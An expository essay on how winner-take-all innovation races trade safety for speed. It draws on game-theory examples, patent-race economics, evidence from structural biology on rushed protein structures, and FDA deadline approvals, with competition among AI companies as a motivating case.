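# Safety and speed in innovation races, with AI development as a case

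## How a race to be first puts safety and speed in conflict

In an innovation race, several developers pursue the same advance, and the first to reach it gains much more than the rest. Firms race for patents, laboratories to publish discoveries, and drug companies to bring treatments to market. A race is winner-take-all if the first to finish receives all or nearly all of the reward. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) compete in a somewhat similar way, although people dispute whether "race" is the right word.

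The safety-speed tradeoff arises because tests and precautions use time and staff that could otherwise bring an advance sooner. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models this tradeoff in AI development by assuming that careful work costs more and moves more slowly than careless work. Even a developer with no rivals faces the tradeoff, since it has to decide when it has tested a product enough. Rivals add a penalty for finishing second, which could push every developer to take less care than they would all choose together.

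### Two firms and one prize

Suppose two firms compete for a prize of $100 million, the profit from a new market. Each decides whether to work carefully or cut corners, without knowing what the other has chosen.

Suppose two firms race for a prize worth 100. If both are careful, they are equally fast, so each has an even chance of winning and gets 50 on average. If only one cuts corners, it always finishes first, but its product fails 40 percent of the time, and then neither firm gets the prize. It gets 60 on average, and its careful rival gets 0. If both cut corners, they are again equally fast. Each wins half the time, and the winner's product works 60 percent of the time, so each gets 30 on average.

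| One firm's expected gain | Rival is careful | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Firm is careful | 50 | 0 |
| Firm cuts corners | 60 | 30 |

Cutting corners raises the firm's expected gain from 50 to 60 if its rival is careful, and from 0 to 30 if its rival also cuts corners. The firm therefore does better by cutting corners whatever its rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both cut corners and each has an expected gain of 30, instead of the 50 each would have if both were careful.

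Neither firm has misjudged anything, since both know the 40 percent figure exactly. Neither gets ahead, because each still has an even chance of winning, and there is now a 40 percent chance that the prize disappears. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the same sequence among AI companies: one reduces its safety testing, the others come under pressure to match it, and all end up investing less in safety than they would like while keeping roughly the same positions.

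In game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, an equilibrium is a set of choices in which no actor can gain by changing only its own. Both firms cutting corners is an equilibrium, because a firm that became careful alone would fall from 30 to 0. If both firms are careful, either could rise from 50 to 60 by cutting corners alone, so that is not an equilibrium.

The example is also a social dilemma. In *Social Dilemmas*, the psychologist Dawes (1980) defines this as a situation in which each individual does better by defecting, whatever the others do, but all do better if everyone cooperates than if everyone defects. One of Dawes's cases is a pollution alert in Eugene, Oregon. Each resident is better off driving, because one car adds almost nothing to the smog, but all are worse off when everybody drives. A social dilemma with only two actors has the structure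 of a prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised puzzles of this form in 1950 as part of the RAND Corporation's work on game theory.

A dilemma for competing firms is not always bad for others. Two shops in a price war would both earn more if both kept prices high, but their customers benefit from the lower prices. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) allows for such benefits, but treats a "race to the bottom" on safety as the harmful kind of dilemma, in which safety falls below both what society needs and what the companies themselves would prefer.

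Analysis of a single decision-maker looks for the best choice in a fixed environment. In multiagent analysis, the environment consists largely of other actors, who respond to each other's choices. Complex-systems approaches add many actors and many rounds of feedback, and look for patterns that nobody could predict from one actor's motives. Examples include recessions and arms races, which *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) lists among the outcomes nobody wants.

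### Other numbers, other games

The result depends on the payoffs. If the chance of failure rises from 40 to 60 percent, cutting corners against a careful rival brings 40, less than the 50 from being careful. Against a rival that cuts corners, doing the same brings 20, while being careful brings 0. Each firm now does best by copying the other, so there are two equilibria, one in which both are careful and one in which both cut corners. The remaining problem is trust, because being careful pays off only if the rival is careful too.

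*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds a similar divide in a much richer model, where two firms decide how far to push a technology that could end the profits of both. A firm continues regardless of its rival when the risk is low relative to the profit from going further, but when the risk is high, it prefers to stop if and only if the rival stops too. The paper cites Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who both indicated in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if every competitor paused.

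When firms don't trust each other, their behaviour depends heavily on what they believe about their rivals. A firm that is sure its rival is cutting corners on safety will cut them too, even if the rival had been careful until then, and the rival will then have good reason to do the same. *To Regulate or Not*, an analysis of an idealised AI race, makes the point that belief in an AI race can have the same consequences as a real one, even if there was no race before.

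The example also leaves out any benefit from speed, because the prize is worth 100 whenever it arrives. But a life-saving drug is worth more if it arrives a year earlier. If cutting corners doubled the prize to 200 by bringing it forward, two corner-cutting firms would expect 60 each, more than the 50 they would get by being careful, and they would face no dilemma. *To Regulate or Not* reports that individual and collective interests conflict only under specific conditions, and that in some long races society would gain from more risk-taking.

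### Who bears the risk

In the example so far, a failure harms only the firm that causes it. Private risk is the chance that a developer's unsafe work destroys its own gains. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) used this kind of risk. Unsafe choices raised a participant's own chance of a setback but did not change the opponent's. Private risk gives a developer a selfish reason to be careful, but in the example that reason is too weak.

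Shared risk is the chance that one developer's unsafe work harms its rivals or people outside the race. If a failed product also scares customers away from the whole market and costs each firm 20, the earlier failure rate of 40 percent gives each firm an expected loss of 8. A firm that cuts corners against a careful rival now expects 52, which is still more than 50, while the careful rival expects to lose 8.

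The total expected damage is 16, but the firm making the decision counts only its own half. If it also had to pay for the rival's loss, it would expect 44, and it would stay careful as long as the rival did. Economists call the uncounted cost, which falls on others, an externality. Helbling (2010), in *What Are Externalities?*, ranks such effects among the main reasons why governments intervene in the economy. In this example, a rule that made firms pay for the damage they do would change the firm's choice without anyone becoming more conscientious. When the victims are all outside the race, the firm may count none of the harm.

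Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calls the AI version the "hazard externality". Each company gains from arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger that its speed adds. With three equal companies and a catastrophe that would ruin them all, each takes into account only a third of the danger it adds. Gan distinguishes this from the incentive to win the prize, which was enough to make the firms cut corners in the first version of the example, where they shared no risk.

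A single figure such as 40 percent also doesn't show how danger builds up over the months or years of development. Researchers therefore often use a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. In Gan's illustration, a hazard of 1 percent a month for a year gives a probability of catastrophe of about 11 percent. The total is a little under 12 percent because a disaster can end the project in a given month only if none did so earlier. The firms' 40 percent, over a year of steady danger, would correspond to a little more than 4 percent a month. Success also has a hazard rate, which a developer tries to raise by speeding up.

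### Three claims that need separate evidence

The usual argument about races has three parts:

- Rivalry makes developers faster.
- Speed makes their work less safe.
- Rivalry therefore makes their work less safe.

All three hold in the example because it is set up so that cutting corners is the only way to go faster and always brings a 40 percent chance of failure. In real industries, each needs its own evidence, and people who have good evidence for one often write as if they had evidence for the others.

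Rivals do not always make a developer faster, because a firm that sees little chance of winning may give up or put its money elsewhere. Fernández Domingos and Han point to economic work that finds an inverted U, in which competition stimulates innovation up to a point and then weakens the incentive to innovate.

Whether speed reduces safety depends partly on how long the danger lasts. A project that runs for three years with a 1 percent risk of disaster each month has about a 30 percent chance of disaster overall, while one that runs for a single year at 2 percent a month has about a 21 percent chance. Gan separates the danger of using a system of a given capability, which grows with time, from the danger of training a stronger one, which grows with each step forward. Slower work means more months of exposure, but it also gives safety research more time to reduce the danger before the next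 step. A developer that slows down and learns nothing may gain no safety. In Gan's main calibration, the benefit of research outweighs the added exposure, so delay lowers the risk, but the model also has cases in which delay only adds exposure.

Even if rivalry raises speed, and speed lowers safety on average, it does not follow that rivalry lowers safety. A firm under pressure might pay for a second team and finish in twelve months instead of eighteen without skipping any tests. Rivalry can also lower safety without raising speed, if a firm cuts its testing budget in order to charge less. And it can raise safety, if buyers reject unreliable products and have alternatives. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a paper about how AI could cause a catastrophe, says that competition does not always reduce safety, because liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can change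 the outcome, and that claims about its effects need evidence from the particular setting.

The hardest question is whether rivalry is the cause. If a company rushed a product that then failed, that is evidence about how speed affects safety, but it is little evidence that rivals caused the rush. Companies also rush when money is running out, when a politician has announced a date, or when people are dying of the disease the product treats. To blame rivalry, one would want to compare the safety of products made by similar developers with more and fewer competitors.

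Fernández Domingos and Han describe direct empirical evidence on competition and unsafe development as limited, and their own experiment fills only part of the gap. Every participant faced an opponent under the same rules throughout. The results can therefore show how people behave in a race, including how they respond to an opponent's choices, but not how the same people would have behaved without an opponent.

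### AI as one case among many

The arithmetic of the two firms also applies to races outside AI. In 2020, Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts presented their model of AI development as applicable to any long-running competition in which reaching a target first brings a large advantage. Their examples were patent races, drug development and the race for a COVID-19 vaccine, whose winner could gain political influence and reputation as well as money. In an article for The Conversation, members of the group also described "hundreds of 'AI races'", some between companies selling marketing software and others between countries that want military systems. The prizes and dangers differ greatly among these races.

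How much carries over from one field to another depends on details that a general model can easily leave out. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), which also claims that its model of the AI race applies widely, notes the important detail that a vaccine maker can profit only after showing evidence that the vaccine is safe, whereas the winner of an AI race can usually release the product and profit without such evidence.

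In the two-firm example, a regulator could test every product before sale, catch every faulty one, and let the other firm have the market if the leader's product fails. The shared damage would then disappear, because no faulty product would reach a customer. A careful firm facing a corner-cutting rival would expect 40 instead of 0, because it would take the market whenever the rival's product failed. Two corner-cutting firms would expect 42 each: 30 from finishing first with a working product, and 12 from finishing second with a working product when the leader's fails. The advantage of cutting corners would shrink from 30 to 2 against a corner-cutting rival, but it would still be 10 against a careful one, so both firms would keep cutting corners. A fine of more than 25 for each product that fails the test would make care the better choice in both cases.

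## What the economics of patent races says about speed

By the late 1970s economists were building formal models of innovation races, mostly with patents in mind. A patent lets the first inventor shut others out of the market for a period, even a rival who independently reaches the same invention a week later, so patent races are nearly winner-take-all. The models are mainly about whether rivals make developers faster. Their results differ, largely because they are built on different assumptions about what a firm can do once it has fallen behind.

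### Races in which nobody can be ahead

In Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), several identical firms each spend a sum at the start to buy a hazard rate of success, and the first to succeed takes the whole prize. If the firms' yearly rates are h₁, h₂ and so on, and H is their sum, firm 1 wins with probability h₁/H, and the first success comes after 1/H years on average.

The formulas are this simple because each rate stays constant. A firm that has worked for five years is no more likely to succeed next month than one that started yesterday. Economists call such races memoryless. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) object in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that such a contest is not really a race, since no firm can ever pull ahead.

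Suppose two firms each succeed at a rate of 0.5 a year. The first success then comes after one year on average, and each firm wins half the time. If firm A drops its tests and its rate rises to 0.75, the total rate is 1.25 and A wins 60 percent of the time. If firm B also drops its tests and reaches the same rate, each firm again wins half the time, and the first success comes after 0.67 years on average. Suppose also that the prize is worth 100, and that an untested product has a 10 percent chance of failing and leaving its maker with nothing.

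| Who drops tests | A's chance of finishing first | Average wait for a success | A's expected gain | B's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 1 year | 50 | 50 |
| Only A | 60% | 0.8 years | 54 | 40 |
| Both | 50% | 0.67 years | 45 | 45 |

Each firm does better by dropping its tests whatever the other does, but if both drop them, each ends up with 45 instead of 50, so this is again a social dilemma. The temptation is much weaker than in the earlier example, where extra speed guaranteed victory over a careful rival, because here it raises the chance of winning by only ten percentage points. If dropping tests brought a failure risk above about 17 percent, a firm with a careful rival would keep them, and above 20 percent it would keep them whatever the rival did. How much safety firms give up therefore depends on how much a little extra speed raises their chance of winning.

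More rivals do not always make each firm work faster. In Loury's model, a firm spends less as the number of rivals grows, because it pays up front and has a smaller chance of recovering the money. The first success still comes sooner, since more firms are trying. Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation*, changed one assumption by having firms pay as they go and stop when somebody wins. Each firm then spends more as rivals are added, because a crowded race ends sooner and a firm that speeds up has to sustain the higher spending only for a short time.

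As a rough example, suppose that doubling a firm's success rate costs four times as much, and ignore interest. Two firms start with a success rate of 0.5 per year each, and two more join. If firms pay up front, each firm's rate falls to about 0.43, and the average wait for a success falls from twelve months to about seven. If they pay as they go, each firm's rate rises to about 0.64, and the wait falls to less than five months. The field gets faster either way, but each firm speeds up only in the second case. This difference matters for safety if the danger comes from what firms leave out when they hurry.

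The extra speed may also not be worth its cost. Loury finds that each firm spends more than is best for society, because it counts the prize it might win but not the chances it takes away from its rivals. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, likewise find that competition in research can push innovation past the best level for society. They add that research may be too fast yet take too little risk, by which they mean uncertainty about how a project will turn out, not danger to the public.

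### Why a firm that is behind may give up

Most research builds on earlier work, so a lead matters. In the first model by Fudenberg and colleagues, a firm's hazard rate rises with its experience, both firms work at the same pace, and each would lose money if both stayed in until the discovery. Under these conditions, a firm that starts one day earlier drives its rival out immediately.

In this model, a follower that is only slightly behind quits at the start of the race because it can foresee what will happen later. At some stage the leader will have enough experience to expect a profit even if its rival keeps competing, and from then on it will not quit. The follower will still expect a loss at that stage and will have to leave, so it saves its money by leaving at the start. The paper calls this early exit "ε-preemption", after the mathematical symbol for an arbitrarily small amount. Discovery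 is partly luck, so the follower's chance of winning may be almost as good as the leader's, but it quits because it has no prospect of becoming the favourite.

Competition returns if a follower can leapfrog, or jump into the lead. This can happen when the research has two stages and the follower gets lucky in the first, or when firms see each other's progress only after a delay. In the paper's model of such delays, a firm can stand still, take one step towards the invention, or sprint and take two, which costs more than twice as much. Near the finish, two firms that are level both sprint. A firm two or more steps behind gives up, and the leader then slows to one step at a time.

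When the gap is a single step, each firm has to guess what the other is doing. Suppose the prize is worth 100, one step costs 8 and a two-step sprint costs 20, and the leader needs one more step while the follower needs two. If the leader takes only one step, the follower can sprint, finish at the same time and have an even chance of the prize. In equilibrium, the leader sprints 60 percent of the time and the follower gives up 76 percent of the time. One step is enough for the leader to finish, so it pays for a sprint only because it cannot see whether the follower is sprinting. If sprinting meant skipping tests, the leader would often skip them to guard against a follower that had already given up.

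Better information makes the follower's position worse. As the information delay shrinks towards zero, the smallest lead is again enough to drive the follower out. A larger prize makes the leader sprint more often and keeps level firms sprinting over a longer stretch of the race. Fudenberg and colleagues count this extra sprinting as waste unless the earlier discovery is worth the extra cost.

*Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) goes further and finds that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. Competition affects the winner only in the first stage, if at all. But when Harris and Vickers allowed for luck in research, in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), they found that the leader works harder than the follower and that effort rises as the gap narrows.

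In these models, the number of competitors is a poor measure of the pressure they are under. Five firms with one far ahead might face less pressure than two firms level with each other, because the leader can take its time and the others have little reason to hurry.

### Why it may catch up or gamble instead

Real firms that fall behind do not always give up. When the chip designer Transmeta unveiled a low-power processor in 2000, Intel promised to match it by mid-2001. *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (Doraszelski, 2003) gives this example and cites several empirical studies in which laggards at least sometimes try to catch up. It also describes how the Human Genome Project, the public effort to sequence human DNA, moved its target date from 2005 to 2003 after the company Celera Genomics challenged it in 1998.

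Doraszelski's model sets a firm's hazard rate at λu + γz^ψ, where u is its current effort, z is the knowledge it has accumulated, and the other symbols are constants that determine how much each contributes. If γ is zero, past work has no effect and the race is memoryless. If γ is above zero, a firm that has accumulated a lot of knowledge can ease off, because its past work may still produce the discovery. The follower eventually works harder than the leader, which is the opposite of what Harris and Vickers found. The race is also not necessarily fiercest when the firms are level.

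A laggard can also change its methods. Suppose a firm is two steps behind and has time for one more attempt. A reliable method gains one step for certain, while a risky one gains three steps one time in ten and otherwise nothing. The risky method gains much less on average, but only it gives the firm a chance of winning. Cabral's *R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance* (2003) gives conditions under which the leader picks the safe technology and the laggard the risky one. In Andrews's *Two Ways to the Top* (2016), catching up by standard methods costs more the further a firm has fallen behind, so a follower that is far enough behind switches to a "crazy" technology that is less likely to work. Cabral's *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (2000) shows that a laggard may choose a less promising path just because it differs from the leader's, since a firm that copies the leader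 tends to succeed only when the leader does. On average, choosing the less promising path makes the laggard fall further behind.

A firm that has fallen behind can give up, in the sense of spending less, and still gamble by spending on riskier projects. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices*, the leader invests more and the follower is more likely to choose the riskier path. A "risky" path in these papers is one whose progress is hard to predict. An unusual way of making a drug can be unlikely to succeed and still be harmless to patients. The conclusion that laggards are dangerous therefore requires a further assumption that the riskier paths are also less safe, for example because skipping tests is the only gamble that could close the gap in time.

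### Should the winner take all?

In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, Lemley (2011) suggests that patent races "might actually be a good thing", though economists have often treated them as wasteful because several firms pay for the same discovery. Different people often invent the same thing at nearly the same time, which weakens the usual argument that nobody would have invented it without the promise of a patent. But the fear that a competitor will get the patent first might still make inventors work faster. Lemley says this partly explains the patent system but does not fully justify the current law.

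The historical evidence is disputed. IPWatchdog's *A Critique of Mark Lemley's "The Myth of the Sole Inventor"* (2011) calls Lemley's analysis "error-ridden" and argues that the patents and court decisions of the time do not support it. Even if Lemley has the history right, near-simultaneous inventions show that several people were close to the same result, but not how quickly any of them would have worked without the others.

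Denicolò and Franzoni (2010), in *On the Winner-Take-All Principle in Innovation Races*, compare giving the first inventor the whole market with letting later independent inventors share it. Sharing can turn the race into a waiting game, in which firms have less reason to invest, and can encourage firms to spend money duplicating existing inventions. In their model, the winner-take-all system performs better in a broad range of circumstances, especially in highly innovative industries. There is also some experimental support for strong prizes, though it concerns novelty rather than speed or safety. Graff Zivin and Lyons, in *The Effects of Prize Structures on Innovative Performance*, ran a field experiment with a large life sciences company and found that a single prize produced significantly more novel innovations than the same total shared among the ten best entries.

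A single prize also gives firms the strongest reason to skip tests. In the two-firm race above, suppose a firm gets 70 for finishing first and 30 for finishing second, unless its own product fails. If its rival keeps its tests, the firm now expects 50 from keeping its own and 48.6 from dropping them. If the rival has dropped its tests, the firm expects 46 from keeping its own and 45 from dropping them. Both firms therefore keep their tests, and the first success comes after a year on average instead of eight months. This calculation assumes that both firms still enter the race and work as hard as before, which Denicolò and Franzoni doubt.

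### Competition and the amount of innovation

The best-known evidence for an inverted U between competition and innovation comes from *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005), which used data that follow firms over several years. Its explanation again depends on who is ahead. Firms that are level with each other innovate to escape a price war, and they gain more by escaping when the price war is fiercer. A firm that is behind would only join the price war by catching up, so tougher competition gives it less reason to try. As competition increases, industries also spend more time with one firm ahead, so the discouraging effect comes to outweigh the encouraging one.

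An earlier version from 2002 tested the theory on patents that British firms obtained in the United States. The data fitted the theory's predictions well, including that the inverted U would be steeper in industries where firms are more evenly matched, and that firms may innovate more under pressure from debt, especially where competition is weak.

The inverted U is weaker evidence about races than it may look. Competition here means how hard firms fight for customers, not how many are pursuing the same discovery. Patent counts are also a poor measure of how much time a firm saved, and they don't show whether it skipped tests to save that time.

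### Ideas that improve with time

In the models discussed so far, the quality of a discovery doesn't depend on when it arrives, unless a firm drops its tests. Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti (2017), in *Researcher's Dilemma*, study a race in which quality depends directly on how long an idea is developed. Each researcher has a breakthrough in private and then decides how long to let the idea mature before publishing. Waiting improves the work, but a rival may publish first and get the credit.

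Suppose the value of a paper grows in proportion to the months spent on it. After ten months, one more month adds 10 percent to its value, and after twenty months it adds 5 percent. If each month of delay reduces the paper's value by 5 percent, a researcher with no rivals will publish after twenty months. If a rival also has a 5 percent chance each month of publishing first, waiting reduces the paper's expected value by 10 percent a month, so the researcher will publish after ten months, and the paper will be half as good. In general, a researcher gains by waiting as long as the monthly improvement exceeds the monthly loss from delay plus the monthly chance that a rival publishes first.

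In the full model, the hazard comes from the rival's decision about when to publish, and the rival makes that decision facing the same hazard. Bobtcheff and colleagues show that the model has exactly one equilibrium when the two researchers are identical. They also find that making researchers better at having ideas and making them better at developing them have contrasting effects on quality. One can see why in the example, where a rival who has ideas more often is more likely to have one ready to publish.

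In the model in *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein 2025), researchers choose which projects to enter. The most promising projects attract the most rivals, so scientists rush them the most and do them worst. Hill and Stein tested this prediction with data on protein structures. Hopenhayn and Squintani cite a related study of US patent records, which found that competition in patent races leads firms to disclose their inventions earlier.

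In the maturation model, nobody works harder or spends more because of a rival. All the extra speed comes from stopping sooner, so speed always lowers quality. In Loury's model, firms instead go faster by spending more, and the invention is just as good. Most real developers can probably do some of both, but a laboratory waiting for a two-year trial to finish may have no way to go faster except to stop the trial early.

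### What happens to everyone else

In most of these models, the worst thing a firm can do is waste money. When Loury says that firms invest too much, the loss is research spending, and it falls mainly on the other firms in the race. In the maturation model, poor work earns its author less credit but does not injure anyone.

Suppose both firms in the two-firm race drop their tests and cause accidents at a combined rate of 0.2 a year, with all the damage falling on people outside the race. The chance of an accident before the first success is 0.2/(0.2 + 1.5), or about 12 percent. The accidents don't change either firm's expected gain, so neither has a new reason to test. Economists including Fudenberg and Koh have since added shared danger to this kind of race.

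Counting accidents could change which results of a patent race look good. When a follower drops out, the winner gets a monopoly, which economists usually regard as bad for customers, but there is also one less developer in a hurry. Rewards that keep several firms racing until the end may bring a useful invention sooner but also cause more accidents. Choosing between these results requires knowing how much harm the extra haste does, which can't be learned from the number of patents or the date of a discovery.

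## What data from science, medicine and software show about rushed work

Economists have written far more theory about innovation races than they have tested. Hill and Stein name only three earlier studies as notable exceptions, and these leave it unclear how much firms race. Cockburn and Henderson (1994), in *Racing to Invest?*, examined how drug companies spent their research money. If the companies were racing, each firm's spending on a line of research should respond to its rivals' spending, but the study found only a weak connection. Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, studied makers of computer disk drives and found that firms behind the technological leader were the most likely to innovate. This is a better fit for models in which followers try to catch up than for those in which they give up.

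Thompson and Kuhn (2020), in *Does Winning a Patent Race Lead to More Follow-On Innovation?*, looked for competing patent applications on the same invention and found that such races are common, especially in information technology. But competing applications, like Lemley's near-simultaneous inventions, don't show that either firm worked faster because of the other. All three studies are about how much firms invest or innovate, and none can show whether faster firms did worse or more dangerous work.

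### How to measure haste in structural biology

Structural biology offers a better test. Biologists usually find a protein's shape by growing a crystal of it, firing X-rays at the crystal, and building a model of the atoms that fits the resulting pattern. Growing a better crystal or building a more careful model takes longer, and the biologists decide when the result is good enough. Most journals require authors to upload the structure to the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that opened in 1971 with seven structures and had nearly 150,000 by 2018.

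Hill and Stein took three measures of quality from the archive and combined them into one index. The first is the resolution of the X-ray data, which is like the sharpness of a photograph. The second is how well the model predicts about a tenth of the data, which the scientist set aside while building it. The third is how many of the model's bonds have angles that real proteins seldom form. The archive calculates or checks all three, so scientists can't inflate the scores of their own work.

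They measured speed as the number of days between a team collecting its X-ray data and uploading the structure. This leaves out the time spent growing the crystal, which can be the slowest step, so they treat their results on speed more cautiously than those on quality.

A structure counted as part of a priority race if a second team had already uploaded a nearly identical one when the archive released the first. This definition includes only races in which both teams at least nearly finished.

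Finally, they estimated each protein's potential, meaning how much attention its structure was likely to attract. They predicted citations from facts a scientist would know before starting, such as the type of protein, the organism it comes from, and how many papers already mention it. The predictions explain only about 18 percent of the variation in citations, but they don't depend on how well the team did the work.

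Hill and Stein's main comparison covers about 16,000 newly solved protein structures from ordinary university and company laboratories. It compares proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th. The more promising proteins were about 60 percent more likely to be in a priority race (roughly 10 percent against 6 percent). Teams finished them about two and a half months sooner, and the resulting structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. If quality follows a bell curve, a drop of that size moves a structure from the median to the bottom quarter.

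### Is competition the cause?

Hill and Stein checked whether promising proteins are harder to solve by adjusting for the size of each structure, which strongly predicts its quality. The estimated effect of potential on quality shrank by only about a tenth. They also compared projects under the same laboratory head, in case careless scientists are drawn to famous proteins. The more promising projects were still of lower quality, by about half a standard deviation, but the difference in speed was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

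The study's main check uses structural genomics groups, which are publicly funded teams that aim to solve the structures of a wide variety of proteins and share the results. These groups published papers on only 19 percent of their structures in the sample, compared with 83 percent for other laboratories, so they had much less to lose by coming second.

Both kinds of laboratory did work of about the same quality on proteins of low potential, but the difference in quality grew as potential rose. Structural genomics groups spent slightly longer on promising proteins, while ordinary laboratories spent less time on them. Hill and Stein subtracted the structural genomics pattern from the ordinary laboratories' pattern, reasoning that any extra difficulty in working on promising proteins should affect both. By this calculation, competition made ordinary laboratories finish promising structures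 over four months sooner and lowered the structures' quality by 0.4 standard deviations.

Hill and Stein consider 0.4 a likely lower bound, because the structural genomics groups may also care a little about being first. But 0.4 could be too high if these groups, which list almost twice as many people per structure, are better equipped to handle difficult proteins. Some of the gap would then reflect their resources rather than their freedom from competition.

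The same comparison suggests that fast work need not be careless. Structural genomics groups took an average of about seven months to go from collecting data to uploading a structure, while other laboratories took about twenty. The genomics groups' structures were at least as good, though their proteins were somewhat simpler. These groups also seldom stopped to write a paper before uploading. By leaving out the paper, a laboratory can evidently save a lot of time without harming the structure.

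Structures that were in a priority race took about five months less than others, but their quality was almost the same, which fits the theory less well. Hill and Stein suggest that scientists rush because they fear a rival, and that a rival's later appearance is a poor measure of that fear. They therefore also compared human proteins with those of other species, since the possible medical uses of human proteins attract more competitors. Human proteins were 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race, and their structures took about two months less work and were 0.2 standard deviations lower in quality. These differences are large for such a small increase in races. Competition plausibly explains them only if fear of rivals rises much more than the number of observed races, and if human proteins don't differ in quality for some other reason, which Hill and Stein admit is hard to prove.

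They also ran a survey experiment that asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results. Each was randomly assigned to read that a competitor was either very unlikely or very likely. Those told a competitor was unlikely expected to need 17 months to finish, and those told one was likely expected to need 11. The second group also planned slightly fewer checks, such as repeating key experiments or reviewing their computer code. An index of these checks fell by 3.4 percent, and the more substantial ones fell by 5 to 10 percent.

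Planned time fell by a third, while planned checks fell much less. Some of the saved time presumably came from putting other projects aside or working longer hours, although a scientist who still promises a "thorough" review might also do it faster. In a larger survey of 8,237 researchers in ten scientific fields, competition shortened planned time in every field and reduced planned checks in nearly all of them. Fewer than one in ten of those contacted completed that survey, and people's stated plans are weaker evidence than their actual behavior.

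Hill and Stein's work bears on all three claims about races, with scientific quality in place of safety. It gives good evidence that rivals make scientists faster and fairly good evidence that rivals make their work worse. It gives less direct support for the claim that the lost time lowers the quality, because nothing in the study changed the time scientists took without also changing the competition they faced. Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan (2021) reached a similar conclusion about competition using a computer simulation in *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help*, and Tiokhin and Derex (2019) tested the idea in a laboratory game.

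### Scientists fear defeat too much

In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2023) measured what scientists lose when another team publishes first. The losing team was only 2.6 percent less likely to publish at all. According to Kellogg Insight (2025), the research magazine of Northwestern University's business school, their data covered more than 1,600 races between 1999 and 2017. Research that came second was almost 20 percent less likely to appear in a top-ten journal and 24 percent less likely to become highly cited.

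The version of the paper published in 2025 estimates that the loser of a race gets 21 percent fewer citations than the winner, a split of about 56–44. These races are therefore far from winner-take-all.

Hill and Stein also found that scientists overestimate both how likely they are to be beaten and how much it would harm them. In the survey experiment, structural biologists put the chance that another team was working on something very similar at 57 percent for an imagined project headed for a medium-impact journal and 72 percent for a high-impact project. In the archive, only 6 to 10 percent of structures were in a priority race. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the archive misses rivals who gave up early or never got a crystal to grow, but the gap is very wide.

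If scientists rush partly because they misjudge the risk, giving them accurate figures might slow them down even if the rewards stayed the same. This remedy is unusually easy to apply, but it would not work in the two-firm example at the start, where both firms knew the odds exactly and still cut corners.

### What it costs to do the work twice

Other scientists usually improve on a rushed structure by solving the same protein again, and Hill and Stein estimate that these later versions eventually close about three quarters of the quality gap. But a better version takes 3.1 years on average to appear, and the second team often has to grow new crystals and start almost from scratch. In Hill and Stein's example, a careful scientist needs a year to produce a good structure, while a hasty one produces a poor structure in six months. If somebody else then takes a year to produce the good one,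 the field has used eighteen months of work to get a structure that needed only twelve.

Hill and Stein estimate that solving a typical structure costs $120,000. They count about 19,000 to 55,000 repeat structures since 1971, depending on how strictly they define a repeat, for a total cost of $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion. With other estimates of the cost per structure, the range widens to between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. For comparison, the Human Genome Project cost about $3 billion.

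The lower figures are more believable. The highest ones include every repeat, even those that did not improve the structure, and are based on the assumption that a careful first team would have made all of them unnecessary. A second team can also sometimes save money by starting from the first structure. The calculation leaves out the value of having a rough structure early, which may be all that a biologist needs to work out what a protein does. Drug design takes more precision, and about 35 percent of the structures from ordinary laboratories fall short of a commonly proposed resolution standard for it.

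Structural biologists once had an informal custom for avoiding this waste. When a team announced that it had crystallised a protein, others usually left that team to solve its structure. The custom makes sense in Hill and Stein's model, because having several teams raises the chance that one will grow a crystal, but after that a second team adds only pressure. The custom broke down as the field grew and fewer unsolved proteins remained. Some journals have since promised to treat papers that come second like those that come first.

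### Regulators who rush to meet a date

Poorly reviewed drugs can hurt people directly, which poor protein structures rarely do. In 1992 the US Congress let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collect fees from drug companies, and in return the agency had to review nine out of ten new drugs by a deadline. The deadline was six months for priority drugs, which promise a significant improvement on existing treatments, and twelve months for standard drugs. Congress cut the standard deadline to ten months in 1997. If the agency missed its targets, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars for staff.

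Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, found that approvals then piled up just before the deadlines. For priority drugs, the hazard rate of approval was eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and by the eighth month it had fallen to a twelfth of its peak. There was no such peak before 1992.

They then followed 337 drugs after approval, comparing those the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with those it approved at other times. The odds of later receiving a black-box warning, the most prominent safety warning on a US drug label, were 3.27 times as high for drugs approved just before a deadline. The odds of withdrawal from the market for safety reasons were 6.92 times as high, but this figure is very imprecise because withdrawals are rare. Given the paper's standard error, the true ratio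 could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.5 to about 32.

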